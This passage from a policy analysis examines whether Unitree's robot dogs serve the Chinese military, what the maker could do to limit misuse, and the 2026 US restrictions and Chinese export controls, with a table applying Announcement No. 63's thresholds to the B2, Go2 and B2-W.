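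Martina found that the 2016 thesis of Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, listed "defense, security, family and education" as possible applications for his robot. Wang had thought of military uses early on, but a student's list of possible applications does not show that he planned to start an arms business.

Direct sales to the PLA are also unproven. Unitree's denial that it sells to "military-related parties" may be true if the term means only the armed forces and arms makers, but it is probably false if the term includes a university with a weapons department, unless resellers handled every such order. In late 2025, months after Kharon reported the North University purchase, Unitree still told The Wire China that it had no business with military-affiliated parties. It did not answer Kharon's questions and, as far as is known, has never publicly explained the purchase.

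Unitree's silence may have a legal reason. In March 2025 Beijing restricted what people may publish about the military. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about how the PLA uses its robots, it could not legally disclose it. Unitree's silence and denials since then are therefore poor evidence of whether it has military ties. The restrictions do not explain Unitree's flat denial in May 2024, which came before them.

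### What a maker can do

Checking every buyer is hard for a cheap robot sold on Amazon but much more practical for the B2, which costs far more and is aimed at industrial firms. Unitree also has some control over resale. The Wire China reports that the company sells in the United States through licensed distributors, and a licence can oblige a distributor to vet buyers and record serial numbers. Unitree's excuse for the Go1 in Russia is therefore less convincing for a large, expensive B1 in the PLA's possession, though a determined army could still buy through a front company.

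In its terms for robot dogs, Unitree prohibits unauthorised modification and makes users promise not to support terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". The last phrase leaves room for Chinese military use, because it does not specify whose security it means and a Chinese officer would hardly think that arming a robot for the PLA jeopardised China's. The terms also do much more to protect Unitree from liability than to stop misuse, since the stated consequence of an unauthorised modification is that Unitree takes no responsibility for the damage. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, has a published policy that prohibits weaponisation outright.

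A software lock sounds stronger, and Unitree can reach at least some robots after selling them. It offers over-the-air updates for the B2. The House committee also cites two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who reported in March 2025 on CloudSail, an undisclosed, preinstalled remote-access service that connected robots to Unitree's servers. They identified 1,900 connected machines. Unitree could perhaps have used such a connection to find or disable a misused robot.

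But an army can keep its robots offline. A lock would also have difficulty detecting a weapon, because the robot's software would register a rifle with its own remote trigger as just a few kilograms of cargo. Unitree deliberately leaves its robots open to outside programmers. Its prospectus describes "secondary development", in which customers use open programming interfaces and development kits to add functions. Laboratories rely on this to run their own walking software. Closing the robots off would hurt those customers most, and research and education brought in 73.6 per cent of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sun.

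Refusing service might work better over time. Legged robots wear out motors and batteries, and a customer that cannot get spares has to strip other robots for parts. Unitree would first have to know who the customer was, which would depend on the checks it promised in 2022.

Unitree probably could not stop the PLA from arming its robots, but it could make this slower and more expensive and stop some less determined buyers. In its known statements, Unitree does not mention refusing a sale, dropping a distributor or disabling a robot.

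### Whether a Chinese company could refuse

Unitree might not be free to adopt a stricter policy. Military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, gives the army many ways to obtain a company's products. Chinese security laws can also compel firms to meet state demands. The House committee cited those laws in raising concerns about user data, but they would presumably make it hard for a company to withhold robots too.

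Sun argues that no one needs to give such an order. A firm does well and receives "Little Giant" status, which brings tax breaks, cheaper finance and access to public procurement. It sells to universities, which were told in a 2017 directive to take a larger part in defence research. Then its founder joins an official standards committee, as Wang did in November 2025, and sits beside people from defence institutes. Each step makes commercial sense, and the firm never has to deal with the PLA. On this account, Unitree "isn't really lying" when it calls itself a civilian company.

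Sun's account explains well how a civilian robot could end up with a rifle on it, but it is weaker as evidence that Unitree's robots came to be armed this way. Sun found no reference to the military in the prospectus and writes that "the absence is itself the evidence", but a company with no military business would also have left the military out. He also calls militarisation the default path for every successful firm in a strategic sector, which seems too strong, because traditional suppliers still do very well. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of Chinese military AI contracts from a Georgetown University research centre, found that eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions.

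Unitree's defenders can also point out that universities and armies outside China buy the same robots. According to The Wire China, the US Army has earmarked more than $60,000 for four Unitree robot dogs since 2023 and told procurement officials that one of them was "highly applicable and effective" for its research laboratory. Police in Topeka, Kansas, bought three because they could not afford Boston Dynamics' robots. If selling to a military laboratory made a company a military supplier, Unitree would be a supplier to the US military as well as China's.

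That is a fair reply to anyone who treats a university purchase as proof of a weapons programme, but it does not address the worry that Beijing could pressure Unitree. The US Army can buy a Unitree robot but has no power over the company, whereas Beijing controls Unitree's tax breaks and writes the laws it must obey.

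## Government restrictions: Washington's lists and Beijing's export licences

In 2026 the US government named Unitree a Chinese military company and barred new models of foreign-made robots from the American market. China then put its more capable legged robots under export licensing. None of these measures limits what the PLA can buy inside China. The B2 can still be sold in the United States, but from 29 December 2026 a Chinese exporter will almost certainly need a licence to ship one.

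### From the first letter to the hearing

On 6 May 2025, all 24 members of the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). They asked the agencies to investigate Unitree and consider adding it to the Section 1260H list, the Entity List and the Covered List.

The lawmakers argued that Unitree was helping the PLA, citing its university customers and the rifle-carrying robot in Cambodia. They were also worried about Unitree robots in the United States. One vendor planned to put 100 of them in a state prison system and eventually aimed for 1,000 installations. The US Army had issued purchasing waivers for two Go1s in September 2023 and for a Go2 a year later. The lawmakers feared that the CloudSail remote-access service would expose American users to surveillance, especially because Unitree stores user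 data in China.

In the committee's press release, *Trojan Horse Tech* (2025), chairman John Moolenaar said that "PLA-connected robots are operating in U.S. prisons". The letter gives no figure for the robots already in prisons and mentions no American purchase of a B2.

In December 2025, nine committee and subcommittee chairmen asked the Pentagon to add more companies to the Section 1260H list (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). The request covered 17 companies, including Unitree and the AI company DeepSeek, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek* (2025). This time the chairmen based their case against Unitree only on Golden Dragon 2024 and Chinese state support. They left out the prisons and the remote-access service, probably because the list is about military ties.

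On 17 March 2026 a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing, *DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics* (2026). Its chairman, Andy Ogles, said America could not risk depending on such technology, according to HSToday's *Hearing Targets Risks to U.S. Infrastructure from Chinese AI and Robotics Systems*. Matthew Malchano, a vice president at Boston Dynamics, told the subcommittee that Chinese companies like Unitree were gaining market share with American police departments and universities, CyberScoop reported.

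Boston Dynamics competes with Unitree, so it stood to gain from restrictions. The witnesses were fairly open about this. The Star's *US sounds alarm over China’s humanoid robots amid security concerns* (2026) reports that they cited increased competition as well as national security. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026) also lists "economic risks" as part of the hearing's purpose.

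### The Section 1260H list

The Pentagon announced on 8 June 2026 that it had added Unitree to the Section 1260H list, which now names 188 companies (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*). It had announced a nearly identical list on 13 February and then withdrawn it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

Section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish the names. It does not freeze a company's assets, block its imports or stop private American buyers from purchasing its products. The practical effect comes from a separate ban on Pentagon contracts with listed companies, which began on 30 June 2026 for direct deals and extends to indirect purchases a year later. The ban on indirect purchases probably matters more for Unitree, because the company sells in the United States through distributors.

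A company can come off the list when the Department of Defense revises it, which must happen at least once a year, or by suing. The phone maker Xiaomi won its case in 2021, when a federal court found too little evidence that it was owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the PLA. In September 2025, a judge upheld the drone maker DJI's listing because of its contributions to China's defence industry. Unitree is not known to have sued. DJI's case looks like the closer precedent, because the Pentagon also calls Unitree a contributor to the defence industry and Xiaomi challenged a designation under an older law.

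### The Covered List

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the list cannot get that authorisation, so the listing effectively bans new models.

The FCC's Covered List entry for foreign-produced advanced robotic devices includes quadrupeds like the B2. The agency's fact sheet names quadrupeds (FCC, 2026). K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives the full definition, which covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), work at a distance from their operator and have a sensor, a network connection and control software. Unitree accepts that the B2 and Go2 fall within the category, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US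 sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report on the company's updated prospectus.

Both robots already had FCC authorisation, so Unitree can still sell them and owners can still use them. Ma does not name the B2-W among the authorised models, so its status is less clear.

The FCC limits changes to authorised robots, however. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, makers have permission until at least 1 January 2029 to send out software updates that protect consumers, but hardware changes need a separate waiver. If Unitree gave the B2 new motors, it might be unable to sell the new version in the United States.

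Whether the FCC (2026) listing covers a robot depends on where it is produced, whatever the maker's nationality. To count as American, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components. The threshold rises in 2029, to 75 per cent according to Sidley or 70 per cent according to K&L Gates. An American company that imports most of its motors and sensors could fail this test.

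A maker that fails can ask the Pentagon for a Conditional Approval. It has to apply by 1 January 2028, disclose its supply chain and state how much it will invest and how many people it will hire in the United States. Unitree's chances look poor because the Pentagon had just named it a Chinese military company.

### The Entity List and the pending bills

The Entity List is the only one of the three that would restrict what Unitree can buy. If Unitree were listed, suppliers would need a licence to send it American goods, including any American chips used in its robots. Unitree does not appear to be on the list as of early December 2026, but this is inferred from accounts of the June and July listings and of the prospectus, which don't mention it being added.

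Congress has considered going further. Moolenaar and two colleagues introduced the GUARD Act on 3 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill would require security agencies to review humanoid and quadruped robots from adversary countries, and any product not reviewed within a year would automatically go on the Covered List (the committee's *Endorsements for the GUARD Act*). The FCC's July decision has already done much of this for new models.

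The annual defence bill included parts of the GUARD Act but limited them to military procurement, the South China Morning Post reported. The American Security Robotics Act would bar the whole federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by "foreign entities of concern", according to Senator Cotton's office. None of these proposals is known to have become law.

A smaller FCC proposal could matter more to laboratories. K&L Gates reports that the commission has proposed cutting from 4,000 to 40 the number of foreign-made robots that can be imported for research and development without authorisation. That would not affect an authorised Go2, but it would make it harder for American researchers to try Unitree's next model.

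### Arming the PLA and spying in America

The lawmakers' two worries need different remedies. The Covered List addresses spying and sabotage inside the United States. The security agencies behind the decision warned that foreign governments could take control of robots remotely or use them to watch Americans, and that the United States could become dependent on foreign suppliers. Their evidence included a September 2025 security flaw that, according to K&L Gates, reportedly affected Unitree robots.

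The ban is incomplete as a security measure. If a Go2 on sale in July was a spying risk, it still is, and so are the ones in laboratories and police stations. The government evidently chose only to stop the problem from growing. The FCC also did not restrict federal purchases, so the US Army is limited instead by the contract ban that comes with the Section 1260H list.

That list is supposed to address the other worry, that American money is helping to arm the PLA. But the US Army is a tiny customer, and losing it will hardly change what Unitree can build. An Entity List designation would put more pressure on the company if it relies on American parts that are hard to replace.

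A US import limit does not stop the PLA from buying Unitree robots in China. It could reduce Unitree's income and therefore its development budget, but this would affect the PLA slowly and indirectly, and the PLA can also buy robot wolves from state-owned arms makers.

### Beijing's and Unitree's objections

Beijing accused Washington of protectionism within a day of the FCC's decision, according to the Associated Press' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry said the rules discriminated against Chinese companies despite being presented as non-discriminatory, and it threatened "resolute countermeasures". Its claim of discrimination has some support in a Reuters report, cited by Ma and based on four sources, that many non-Chinese suppliers would probably get exemptions.

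Unitree has been more restrained, warning investors in its prospectus that it might be unable to sell future models in the United States and that the FCC could later withdraw its existing authorisations. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI institute, argued that losing cheap Chinese robots would raise costs and slow research in the United States.

Supporters of the ban partly concede the point about protectionism. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* describes the decision as mainly a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates for American manufacturers. On security, supporters argue that the government should act before foreign robots become as deeply embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment did in telephone networks.

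That argument is reasonable, but the terms of the exemption suggest that industrial policy was a large part of the motive. A plan to hire American workers does not make a robot harder to hack, though it does reduce dependence on foreign factories, which the agencies count as a security risk in itself.

### Announcement No. 63

On 30 November 2026, China's commerce ministry and customs administration issued Announcement No. 63, which requires an export licence for certain legged robots, parts, software and technology from 29 December. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the ministry said the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, but did not mention rifles. It said it would approve applications that meet the requirements.

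Rui Ma, a China technology analyst quoted in the Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026), said that Beijing wants to limit the transfer of dual-use technology to foreign militaries. The controls may also be retaliation, since they came four months after the threat of countermeasures, though withholding robots that Washington is trying to keep out would be an odd punishment. Controls on parts and know-how would hurt American robot makers more.

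The announcement sets seven tests for legged robots, and a robot that meets any one of them is subject to export control. Wheel-legged robots face the same seven tests, with higher thresholds for speed, range, jumping and climbing. The table applies the tests to figures published by Unitree and its resellers. The results are an interpretation of those figures, not a ruling by the Chinese authorities. "Unclear" means there is no firm figure.

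| Test | Legged threshold | B2 | Go2 | Wheel-legged threshold | B2-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery and rated load | 80 kg | 100 kg, meets | about 23 kg, misses | 80 kg | 115 kg, meets |
| Stable operation in heat or cold | 55 °C or −30 °C | 55 °C, meets | unclear | 55 °C or −30 °C | unclear |
| Radio-set or satellite communication | any | unclear | unclear | any | unclear |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 21.6 km/h, meets | 18 km/h, misses | 25 km/h | 20 km/h, misses |
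| Range | 15 km | 20 km, meets | unclear | 25 km | 50 km, meets |
| Jump length | 60 cm | 160 cm, meets | unclear | 100 cm | unclear |
| Climbing height | 30 cm | 40 cm, meets | 16 cm, misses | 80 cm | unclear |

The B2 meets six of the seven criteria. It needs a special configuration to reach its top speed of 6 metres a second, but Unitree would still need a licence even if it limited the speed of every B2. The B2-W doesn't meet the speed criterion but does meet the one for range, and even the resellers' lower figure of 25 km would be just enough.

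The 80 kg weight limit includes the battery and the rated load, so a 60 kg B2 carrying 40 kg counts as 100 kg. The announcement does not define "rated load", but using the B2's standing load of 120 kg would only put it further over the limit. The Associated Press leaves out the load and gives the limit as 80 kg with batteries, which the B2 would not exceed. An alternative limit of 65 kg applies to the robot without its battery, and the B2 does not reach it.

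### The small robots and the software

The Go2 is a closer case, and it matters because the PLA has filmed it with a rifle. It is well below the weight and climbing limits. Unitree's specifications give a top speed of 18 km/h, for the most capable version. But a Go2 that walked at 4 km/h for four hours, the upper end of CCTV's figure for the small scout in Cambodia, would cover 16 km and pass the range test. A basic Go2 with a small battery probably would not. The B1, probably the armed robot in Cambodia, weighs about 70 kg with its 20 kg walking load, so it also misses the weight test.

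The announcement refers only to maximum climbing height, so it is also unclear whose software counts. In *MUJICA*, the Go2-W climbed 80 cm, exactly the threshold for a wheel-legged robot, but it was running a laboratory's control program. If officials judge a robot by what it can do with any software, the controls could cover many more machines than the maker's specifications suggest.

When a robot's figures come close to a threshold without meeting it, the exporter must state them on the customs form, and customs can hold the shipment while it questions them.

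Finished humanoids are mostly exempt, because the announcement excludes one- and two-legged robots unless they can join together into a controlled machine. But the controls on software and technology cover all legged robots, including humanoids. They extend to operating systems, simulators, systems for training models, robot hands, navigation and the coordination of robot groups. Motion-control technology used in basic research is exempt.

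Read literally, this could bring even a basic Go2 back under export control, since it runs on software designed for a legged robot. The announcement leaves unclear whether a separate licence is needed for software already installed on an uncontrolled robot, or for an update sent to a customer abroad. Unitree could therefore need Beijing's permission to send a security update even if Washington had already allowed it.

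Spare parts raise a similar problem. A joint unit designed for a controlled robot needs a licence if its peak torque is above both 200 N·m and 100 N·m per kilogram of its weight. The B2's strongest joint produces about 360 N·m, so the unit is controlled if it weighs less than about 3.6 kg.

These rules give Beijing a say in which foreign armies get a B2. If the robots in the Abu Dhabi exercise were B2s, a similar shipment from China would now need a licence. The rules also make it harder to describe the robot as purely civilian, because the Chinese government now treats robots with the B2's published capabilities as dual-use.

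### The effect on Unitree's business

Unitree went public on Shanghai's STAR Market in August 2026, days after the FCC's decision. It offered about 40.4 million shares, or 10 per cent of the enlarged company, to help pay for 4.2 billion yuan of planned projects, including a factory and new robots.

The American restrictions put a fairly small part of Unitree's revenue at risk. The United States provided 13.3 per cent of revenue in the latest period the prospectus covers, down from 19.5 per cent in the previous period, and the main models are still on sale there. The loss will grow as those models age. Unitree replaced the Go1 after about two years, and the B2 is already three years old.

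The Chinese controls affect more of Unitree's business, because more than 40 per cent of its revenue came from abroad in each of the three periods. Stan (2026) reported in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* that the company's shares fell after the announcement. The exemption for finished humanoids should limit the damage, and the cheapest robot dogs may also fall outside the controls. The B2 is not exempt, so its foreign sales will depend on how quickly the ministry grants licences and how often it refuses them.
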